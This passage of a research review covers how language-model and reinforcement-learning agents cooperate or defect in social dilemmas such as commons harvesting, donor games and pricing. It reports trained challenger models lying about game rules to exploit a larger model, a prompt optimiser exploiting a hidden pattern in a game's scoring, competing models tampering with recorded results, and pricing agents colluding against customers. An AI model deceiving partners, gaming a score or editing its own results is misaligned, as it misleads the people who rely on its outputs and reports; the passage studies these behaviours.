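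Fines also reduced rewards among the envious grid-world agents of 2018, but they worked because the agents learned over many episodes that over-eating was no longer worthwhile. A fine can make a language model contribute more only if the model treats it as a reason to do so. If the model treats the fine as hostile, it may retaliate or withhold contributions instead.

### Remedies outside the agent

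Grid-world researchers mostly tried to fix selfish behaviour by changing an agent's reward or learning rule, while many researchers working with language models have changed the game or the information that agents receive.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested reputation with a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each, and no two play together twice. One member of each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process runs for ten generations.

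Average wealth rose over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little change. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. Agents gave between 50 and 54 per cent in the first generation of the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of early generosity, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold. The option to punish raised Claude's results further but hurt Gemini's agents, which used it in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude's. All three models are now old, but the differences between them are a reason not to generalise from a single model.

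Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied how agents might form norms in a commons when nobody tells them how actions lead to payoffs. Agents can see how well others are doing and imitate them, and each round they propose and vote on a rule for the group. The team removed imitation, voting or both in simulations of up to 50 rounds with three models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only imitation lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so adding imitation to voting seems to have shortened survival overall, possibly because agents who copy whoever is richest may copy someone who is overfishing.

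A simulation in this study also ends when the first agent starves. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models with an altruistic starting norm sometimes fished so cautiously that they caught too little to feed themselves. Their survival times can look the same as those of groups that emptied the lake.

Tewolde and colleagues made the broadest comparison of remedies. They note that reinforcement learners have to be built for a particular set of rules, while the same language model can read and play under any of them. They tested four changes to their one-shot dilemmas:

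- Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round.
- Under reputation, partners change every round, but players see one another's records.
- A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the choice to it, following a published plan that depends on who else delegates.
- A contract moves points between players according to what they do.

Players propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use. In the team's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Repeating the game encourages cooperation because defecting now can reduce later payoffs. A player who always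 cooperates with a cooperator expects 10 points in total. One who defects at the start, and whose partner then defects for good, expects 3 points from the first round and 4 from the rest, for a total of 7.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four changes can make cooperation a rational outcome, but the models used some better than others. In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

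| Change to the game | Average over the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed what little cooperation existed in the unchanged games but raised cooperation almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts. The gain came from poor cooperators, often GPT-4o, becoming rare, not from any model learning. Still, the result supports an old lesson from opponent shaping that self-interested agents can cooperate when the situation rewards cooperation.

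The weak results for reputation are harder to interpret. Extra information about earlier partners made cooperation slightly less common here, whereas Claude agents in the donor game had done better with it. The studies used different models and different games, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can test whether an agent is following habit or responding to incentives by changing the payoffs so that its usual behaviour is no longer the best choice. An agent trained on the new rewards should change its behaviour, while one following a habit will not. The zero-risk game is one such test, and Bin Tareaf ran another with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects, and normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting,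 so it should refuse any offer below 40.

Only one of twelve models set the right threshold for accepting offers, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. This suggests that free-riding by reasoning models resembles the grid-world finding more than ordinary models' generosity resembles learned cooperation, because reasoning models are more likely to act on the payoffs. However, one small model is weak evidence, and Huynh and colleagues found models that could calculate the better choice but did not make it.

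Researchers can also leave the payoffs alone and change the wording. Listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, whereas renumbering a grid-world agent's actions before training should make no difference on average, because the numbering is arbitrary. Effects as large as the 58-point drop were not typical. Changes in presentation alone made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, against 56 of 111 for changes in content, such as giving the agent a selfish personality. Telling a model to reason step by step, which counted as a change in content, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

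The right remedy depends on why an agent fails to cooperate. Making cooperation more rewarding should work on an agent that learns from reward, but may do little for a language model that contributes the same amount at every level of risk. Rewording the prompt may change that model's behaviour at once, though another rewording could change it back.

| Finding from the reinforcement-learning games | Did it recur with language models? | Is the cause similar? |
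|---|---|---|
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Yes in most 2024 models; less often in newer ones, except under scarcity | Partly: the temptation is the same, but weak models also misjudge the consequences of rules they have read |
| Removing rivals preserves the resource | Rarely: agents propose expulsion but vote it down | No: the vote depends heavily on how and when the removal happens |
| Selfish agents free-ride on a public good | Yes in some reasoning models; others keep contributing | Partly: models deduce or follow a selfish strategy and do not learn it from reward |
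| Selection by individual payoff favours defectors | Yes, especially in large groups | Largely: payoffs decide which strategies spread |
| Reciprocity supports cooperation | Yes with repeated partners; unreliable when it depends on reputation | Partly: some models see that cooperating pays, while others follow a fixed habit |
| Punishment restrains free-riders, at a cost | Mixed: it helped one model and harmed several | Mostly not: a fine does not retrain the model |

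## 2024 to 2026: language models inside the original grid worlds

Choosing a monthly catch or a number of tokens is much simpler than playing Clean Up, so the experiments with fisheries and common pots changed the game as well as the agents. Other researchers have put language models into the original grid worlds, where an agent has to walk to the river, turn towards the dirt and fire a cleaning beam. These experiments are the closest available comparisons with the reinforcement learners, although they also change some of the rules.

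### From grid to text and back

A language model that reads only text needs a written description of the grid world instead of an image. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, first gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the map of Commons Harvest as a grid of symbols, but the models had trouble locating objects. The team switched to sentences with coordinates, such as one placing an apple from tree 6 at row 9, column 20. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, produced similar descriptions from Melting Pot's images. Their program cuts the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, matches each square to a labelled example, and lists the coordinates of every object it finds. OpenSocialJax instead prints the agent's 11 by 11 view as a map of letters and digits, with numbered rows and columns, and lists the available actions and what each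 would do.

Each system then converts the model's answer into a move. In the 2024 systems, the model names a destination or a target, and an ordinary path-finding program works out the steps. In OpenSocialJax, the model chooses each step itself by replying with an action's number, such as 2 for a step east. If the reply is invalid, the agent stays where it is.

Weak models can fail at this stage, before cooperation becomes relevant. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters direct control of the players in Clean Up. In 5,250 decisions, it fired the cleaning beam 95.8 per cent of the time and did nothing the rest of the time. It never turned to face the dirt, so its failure to clean is not evidence of selfishness. These errors disappeared when the model chose from a short menu of feasible tasks that a program then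 carried out, but without further training it still earned almost no reward in two of three games.

### Cooperative agents that would not fight

Mosquera and colleagues put three agents in Commons Harvest, with GPT-4 choosing the actions and GPT-3.5 doing most of the planning and reflection. They gave some groups no personality and told others to be cooperative or selfish, with or without an explanation of what that meant in this game. Over ten runs per condition, groups without a personality earned the most and cooperative groups the least.

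The team attributes this mainly to the zapping beam. Cooperative agents seldom fired it, even at players who were stripping the trees, although it was their only direct way to stop those players. The instruction to cooperate made agents less aggressive but had little effect on their restraint in harvesting, since agents in every condition moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often. When the team told all three agents that one named player was selfish, the other two aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at that player.

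In another test, two agents faced two of Melting Pot's greedy bots. The bots earned more on average, even though they moved half as often as the agents. In half the runs, at least one agent still beat a bot. The full-sized simulations cost $7 to $16 each on average and took two to nearly four hours, so running many more than ten is expensive.

### Guessing the other player's strategy

Cross and colleagues wanted an agent that could work out what kind of player it had met. Their GPT-4 agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, keeps a list of written guesses about each opponent, such as "always plays rock", and tests them against what the opponent does. In the rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma games, where players gather tokens and then confront each other, the loop runs after every confrontation:

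1. The model infers what the opponent played from its own tokens and the reward it received, because it cannot see the opponent's tokens.
2. The program checks the prediction that each guess had made. It sets $r = 1$ for a correct prediction and $r = -1$ for a wrong one, and updates the value of the guess with $V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$.
3. If no guess has reached a value of 0.7, the model writes a new one after reading the history and up to five of the best earlier guesses.
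4. The model predicts the opponent's next choice, using the best guess if one has passed 0.7 and otherwise making a separate prediction from each leading guess.
5. It decides which tokens to collect in response, and the path-finder takes it to them.

A guess whose score starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, with the score rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction after that lowers the score to 0.23, so the agent quickly drops a guess when the opponent changes strategy.

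Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios, for five episodes each, and compared it with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and OPRE. The table gives average rewards in some of these scenarios.

| Scenario | Hypothetical Minds | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, opponent always plays rock | 50.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, opponent counters the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
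| Cooking, skilled partner | 628.3 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Cooking, partner who does nothing | 426.8 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates | 78.7 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner defects | 21.9 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner plays tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

The language model was far better at exploiting a predictable opponent in rock-paper-scissors. Its lead over OPRE in cooking is less impressive, because OPRE's scores come from the 2022 baselines, which had hardly learned to cook. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only social dilemma among the four games, OPRE had the highest average in eight of ten scenarios.

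Cross and colleagues think OPRE won by gathering tokens more efficiently. GPT-4 often guessed its partner's strategy correctly but then crossed the map for tokens when there were closer ones. It did best with partners who reward good judgement, such as tit-for-tat players and defectors who begin to cooperate once punished. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4 received the rules in its prompt and used a path-finder to move. A 1,000-step episode cost about $10.

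### Eight newer models and hidden rules

The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in OpenSocialJax, which adds hidden rules to both games so agents must learn from experience as well as from the prompt.

In its version of Clean Up, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Players must lighten dark waste twice before they can clear it. A player makes a tool by picking up two parts in order from four kinds of station, which gives 16 possible pairs. Seven of them work. Five clear light waste of one colour each, one lightens medium waste and one lightens dark waste. Players are not told which pair has which effect, and there are 57,657,600 possible assignments.

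In this version of Commons Harvest, apples come in up to five colours and ripen in three stages. An apple's colour and its stage when eaten determine how many points it is worth and how fast its cell regrows. In one recorded game, a cyan apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 over-ripe. The prompt explains the regrowth rule that creates the dilemma.

Five copies of one model form a team and play five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and hidden rules. The full test uses three random seeds, each with its own map and rules. Agents cannot talk or see one another's scores. A program records what each agent has discovered, and the agent keeps its own notes, which it condenses into a short list of lessons after each trial. Its weights never change, but it updates its record of what earned reward, so it can adjust to reward more directly than the models in most of the simpler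 games.

| Model | Clean Up: step of first apple, trials 2–5 | Clean Up: change from trial 2 to trial 5 | Harvest: points per agent | Harvest: apples eaten at the best-paying stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | Cleaning and returns stay high | 13.5 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 74 | Both fall | 10.2 | 52% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 94 | Both fall | 8.9 | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75 | Cleaning and returns stay high | 8.3 | 35% |
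| GLM-5.3-Flash | 153 | Cleaning falls slightly, returns fall | 8.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 179 | Both fall | 9.3 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 188 | Both fall | 8.9 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 257 | Cleaning rises as it learns the tools | 8.4 | 37% |

### Learning to leave the cleaning to others

Almost every team did better in the second trial of Clean Up than in the first, because the agents had worked out most of the tools they would ever know. In several teams the gain then faded. Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the work with the effective number of cleaners,

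$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared. The number is 5 if all five clean equally, 2 if two agents do half each, and 1 if one agent does everything. It fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to make tools.

A fall can be harmless if the team has only divided its labour. The Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma teams seem to have done this, since they cleaned about as much in total as before. The GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek teams cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

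The agents' notes show how this happened. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while another copy of the same model cleared 49 cells and ate none. One agent's lesson was "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Reinforcement learners make a similar mistake when they credit their apples to harvesting alone. But the prompt may have encouraged it by making each agent's own score its objective.

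### The orchard runs out

No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial of Commons Harvest. The GPT and open-weight models stripped it early every time, and all except GPT-6-Sol scored little more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as possible. Teams of Claude agents made the orchard last much longer because they waited for apples to regrow.

Claude's higher score came at least as much from eating more apples as from restraint. Dividing each model's points by its average points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and 13 to 14 for the others. The rest of Claude's lead came from eating apples at the stage when they were worth the most points. DeepSeek's and Claude's agents both had correct information about 76 per cent of the payoffs, but DeepSeek's used it much less.

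The apples in Claude's orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later ones. Every agent was a copy of Claude, but from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that the others would eat whatever they spared. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol each controlled one agent and three open-weight models (the larger Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) controlled the others. In Clean Up, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The river stayed clean enough for the mixed team to collect more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

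In Commons Harvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models did on their own. Claude's agents had been leaving some apples so that more would grow, but they soon noted that the other agents took these, and stopped.

Reinforcement learners had sustained the original commons by zapping one another out of the game, and one Claude agent tried this on the worst over-eater without success. In this version, a zapped player misses only 12 steps, plus the time it takes to walk back. Zaps are weak in other text versions too. A zapped player missed five steps in the experiment by Mosquera and colleagues, and *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of Clean Up that cuts the penalty from 50 steps to 5 because language models take so long over each step. Nobody has tested whether a stronger zap would let language models defend an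 orchard.

Three seeds are very few for ranking eight models, and the hidden rules make low scores hard to interpret. In the first trial, for example, teams of Qwen3.5-4B took an average of 324 steps to clear any waste, so their low returns reflect trouble with the tools more than any attitude to cooperation. The ban on communication also keeps the language models from using the ability that most distinguishes them from the older agents.

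The largest gap is that Guo and colleagues did not train any reinforcement learners on the same tasks. They say that training agents to adapt to the hidden rules is an open challenge. Scores from SocialJax cannot substitute for the missing comparison because its games have different rules. The study therefore shows that language models fail in ways that resemble the older failures, but it does not show which kind of agent cooperates better.

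### Models that write the policy as code

A language model can also write a program that then plays the game without it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) applies this method, called policy synthesis, to Clean Up and Gathering. The model writes a Python function that returns an action for each player. Software checks the code for dangerous operations and gives it a short trial run. Ten players then all use the function for 1,000 steps, and the model revises the code using the results. The table gives the group's total reward per step before and after three revisions.

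| Source of the policy | Clean Up | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Q-learning | −0.16 | 0.77 |
| Program that walks to the nearest apple | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first attempt | −1.01 | 1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised | 1.37 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 0.45 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised | 2.75 | 4.59 |

These revisions used measures of equality, sustainability and peace as well as reward. With reward alone, Gemini reached only 1.79 in Clean Up. Gallego explains that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same reward, so reward alone does not indicate which mistake to correct. With the extra measures, Gemini wrote code that sends more players to the river as pollution rises. Each condition had only three runs and their ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

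The Q-learner is a weak baseline. It used a table of values over eight hand-made features and trained for 1,000 episodes, so beating it does not show that the programs would beat the deep networks of earlier years. The programs also read the whole state of the game, while most grid-world agents observe only a small window.

A more basic difference is that one program controls every player, so nobody can gain by defecting. Gallego (2026) acknowledges in a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, that this turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. There, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper code given to the model that wrote the policies. With Gemini writing the policies, total reward in Clean Up rose to 3.20 per step. When the goal was total reward, the programs made some players clean permanently, and the worst-off player lost 211 points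 on average. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, the programs written by Gemini rotated the cleaning. The worst-off player then gained 290 points, and total reward fell by only 1 per cent.

These programs resemble the hand-written rules that won the 2023 Melting Pot contest. Both specify a division of labour that reinforcement learners rarely find by trial and error, and a language model can now write it. The contest was harder in one respect, because entrants did not know which players would be teammates. The winner's agents had to line up at a wall to share out the work, whereas Gallego's program receives each player's number. The contest also included outsiders, and the winning rules often treated them badly. Gallego scored the cooperative programs only with copies of themselves, so how they would treat outsiders is unknown.

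## 2025 to 2026: training language models in social dilemmas

The language models that fished in GovSim or cleaned the river in OpenSocialJax kept the same weights throughout the experiments. But AI companies do train their models with reinforcement learning, and researchers are extending that training to settings with other agents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a model to negotiate, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains one to bargain with several buyers. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses Avalon, a game in which players hide which side they are on. Language models can therefore be studied with the same question as the agents in the 2017 experiments, which is what self-interested learners do when they share an environment.

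### Greedy drift

The closest equivalent of those early experiments comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma pays 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt never names the game, and it calls the two actions A and B so that models are less likely to recognise it.
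- In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both send a message before they say how many coins they want.

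If the players together ask for more items than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. Two players who both ask for all ten coins get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100 and the average is 50. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both do better in the long run if they ask for nothing when they hold the losing one. In any single round, though, the player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for everything, and the other player loses 50.

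The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models by reward. In its basic form, a model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Sampling many answers at every turn of a long game would cost too much, so Piche and colleagues played $K$ complete games from the same random starting conditions and compared those. The advantage of a player's move in round $t$ of game $k$ is

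$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

where $G_t$ is the player's discounted reward from that round to the end. In the ordinary version, which they call multi-agent GRPO, models train in self-play and each player learns only from its own reward.

This training led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with more than the greedy payoff and fell to that level as they trained. In the two splitting games, which were harder, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. Some models therefore had no cooperative habits to lose in the harder games, but pretraining on human text was not enough to protect the models that had them. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands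 but still asked for all the coins.

### A remedy that rewards reciprocity

LOLA had made small networks reciprocate by taking account of how the other player learns, but its cost grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper form of opponent shaping that Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It replaces player 1's advantage in round $t$ with

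$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

Here $A_t^2$ measures how well the round went for player 2, the sum measures how well player 1 has done recently, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. When $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary GRPO.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and player 1 makes a generous move, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +2 for player 2. If player 1's advantage in the previous round was +2, the extra term is 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 3.24, so the move gets a credit of 2.24 and training makes it more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the move gets a credit of −4.24 and training makes it less likely. An agent trained on these credits learns to be generous when it has been doing well and to withhold when it has not. In these games, how well it has been doing usually depends on how the other player has behaved.

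The team also saved earlier versions of the agent and used one as the opponent in about half the games. The next table shows average points per round for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over eight training runs. Where two figures appear, they are in the order the players are named.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
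| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The trained agents cooperate with one another, lose little to greedy players and take some advantage of partners who always cooperate. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50, so the method worked well in those six. The team also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the splitting games, where it is harder to say what counts as the other player's last move.

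### Exploiters

Melting Pot had shown that high scores in self-play prove little, so Piche and colleagues also trained challengers solely to profit from a fixed opponent. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, a challenger with 7 billion parameters was exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly. It did this partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A challenger also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though in a single run.

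The challengers learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent because nothing else they tried earned a higher reward. This is stronger evidence than the table, since each challenger could train against the agent it was trying to beat. But the challengers were ordinary learners of the same size and family as their target. A larger model, or one trained in opponent shaping, might find a weakness they missed.

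Opponent shaping can also be used for exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in repeated two-choice games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, each earning 1 point per round. The team then turned one player into a shaper. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100 rounds, using its total points from all of them. The shaper's prompt also included a count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its play changed what the other player learned.

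The shaper first kept its partner cooperating, then gradually withdrew its own cooperation. It ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10, less than the partner would have earned from mutual defection. Showing a player the longer record without the slower updates did not produce this effect. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating was in the shaper's interest, the same method helped both players. Without it, 90 per cent of runs settled on hunting hare, with an average of 1.30 points, and with it both players earned 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, play with a shaper ended in cooperation only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

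### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, propose a way for agents to learn to cooperate without a special learning rule. It relies on in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt to what it has just seen without changing its weights. The idea builds on an explanation of why shaping works from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Agents in that paper condition their behaviour on long records of one another's play.

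Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's training games are against another learner. The other half are against simple players that react only to the previous round, with probabilities of cooperating chosen at random. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it has, so it has to work this out from the moves. Weis and colleagues tested the steps that lead from this arrangement to cooperation one at a time:

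1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to identify each opponent's habits within a game and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the gain. Extortion works because the frozen agent adapts to whatever pays.
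3. They let two extortionate agents train against each other. Each agent's pressure on the other raised cooperation within games, and the weight updates then reinforced it until both were mostly cooperating.

When the team combined all this in one mixed pool, agents converged on cooperation under two different learning algorithms. They defected if they trained only against other learners, or if the program identified their opponent at the start. An agent that knows whom it is facing has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent cannot extort it. The second control is more convincing because the first removed some preliminary training as well as the simple players.

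The agents were small sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a series. Language models are also sequence models, but the team trained these agents only on records of the prisoner's dilemma and tested them only in that game. VentureBeat nevertheless reported the work as training "an LLM agent". The mechanism could apply to language models because they adapt in context, but habits learned from human text might strengthen it or interfere with it.

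When Piche and colleagues kept the store of earlier opponents but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. Varied partners alone were therefore not enough here, though they were in the other study. The kind of variety may explain the difference, since earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy include few that would reward it for reciprocating. Training a language model against a pool of random strategies would test this explanation.

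### Training partners and price wars

The effect of training partners is clearest in a pricing game, where cooperation between the players is collusion at their customers' expense. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices as one of two competing firms. In self-play, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters settled close to the competitive price and ignored what its rival did. It learned to keep prices at the monopoly level against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the price cuts of a rival that regularly undercut it.

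When each of these last two agents was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. To find out whether anything kept prices high, Tran and Yu duplicated a running market, forced one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compared the two versions. The agents trained against the copying rival did not react, so the firm that cut its price gained. The agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, and the firm that had made it lost money, although this happened in only four of nine training runs. The two pairs would have seemed equally cooperative if judged only by their profits or prices.

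The models never learned on their own the best reply to the undercutting rival, a costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances, too seldom for GRPO to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into a tenth of the replies, the models in all nine runs learned to use them, but mostly in situations like those where the wars had been inserted. Simple Q-learners, which start by trying every price, found the strategy without help in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. A pretrained model's sensible initial behavior can keep it from trying moves that a more naive learner would eventually discover.

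### Training on other tasks and on team scores

Most language models never train on a social dilemma, but ordinary post-training may still change how they play one. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models at three stages: after pretraining, after imitation of example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Averaged over six games, seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after imitation and 11 after the final stage. Most of that increase came before any training on preferences or rewards.

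With the longer record, the finished models also cooperated less than the pretrained ones in each of the six games. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, finished models cooperated 9 to 12 per cent of the time and pretrained models 53 to 54 per cent. But the pretrained models cooperated about half the time in that game whatever the payoffs, so their higher rate may reflect insensitivity to the payoffs more than any willingness to cooperate.

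Rewarding the whole group does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent has to avoid a hidden unsafe option that only its partner can identify, at a cost to the partner. An automatic method rewrote the instructions given to the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's score, which depended mainly on team success. Success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of agents that paid to help fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on a pattern that Malenfant had built into the game, in which the unsafe option always looked the most valuable. Success fell to 12.5 per cent without the pattern and to zero when the pattern was reversed. This method changed only the prompt, but training with rewards could also teach models such shortcuts.

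Language models that compete during training may tamper with recorded results, whereas an agent in a grid world such as Clean Up cannot edit its score. *The Missing Half* (2026) trained three models in parallel as rivals and checked for such tampering. The model that started with the best recorded accuracy scored lowest for tampering, and the two behind it scored substantially higher.

### How far the older methods carry

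Exploiters transferred most easily from the older toolkit. They need only a frozen agent and a learner to train against it, and they exposed a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B that ordinary play would not have shown. Fixed partners have also been useful in training. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three hidden-role games. The largest and steadiest gains came from training one player beside frozen teammates. The trained player's win rate rose from 57 to 81 per cent in the training games and from 40 to 54 per cent in games it had not trained on, but training for too long reduced its win rate in the latter. Because these games are team contests rather than social dilemmas, the results are evidence about overfitting but not about greed.

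Opponent shaping has transferred only under favourable conditions. Advantage Alignment needs the other player's advantages during training. A laboratory that trains both players can supply these, but competing companies would have little reason to share them. When Piche and colleagues applied the Qwen settings to Olmo 3 without adjustment, all three runs broke down into malformed text after about 400 steps. Each run of Trust-and-Split also took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

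All the shaping experiments with language models had two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) suggests that shaping can work with more, though its agents were not language models. In a simulation of companies deciding how much to invest in addressing climate change, Advantage Alignment kept finding the same good solution with up to ten agents, while training on the sum of rewards failed with more than two.

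Garcia Segura's shaper benefits from a partner that updates its weights after every few rounds. This would matter for a deployed model only if its developer trained it on its interactions with other agents. Extortion through in-context learning doesn't require weight updates, because a model can adapt within one long conversation. That makes it the more immediate possibility for deployed systems, but so far the evidence for it comes from small networks playing a single game.

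## How researchers now judge the reliance on reinforcement-learning games

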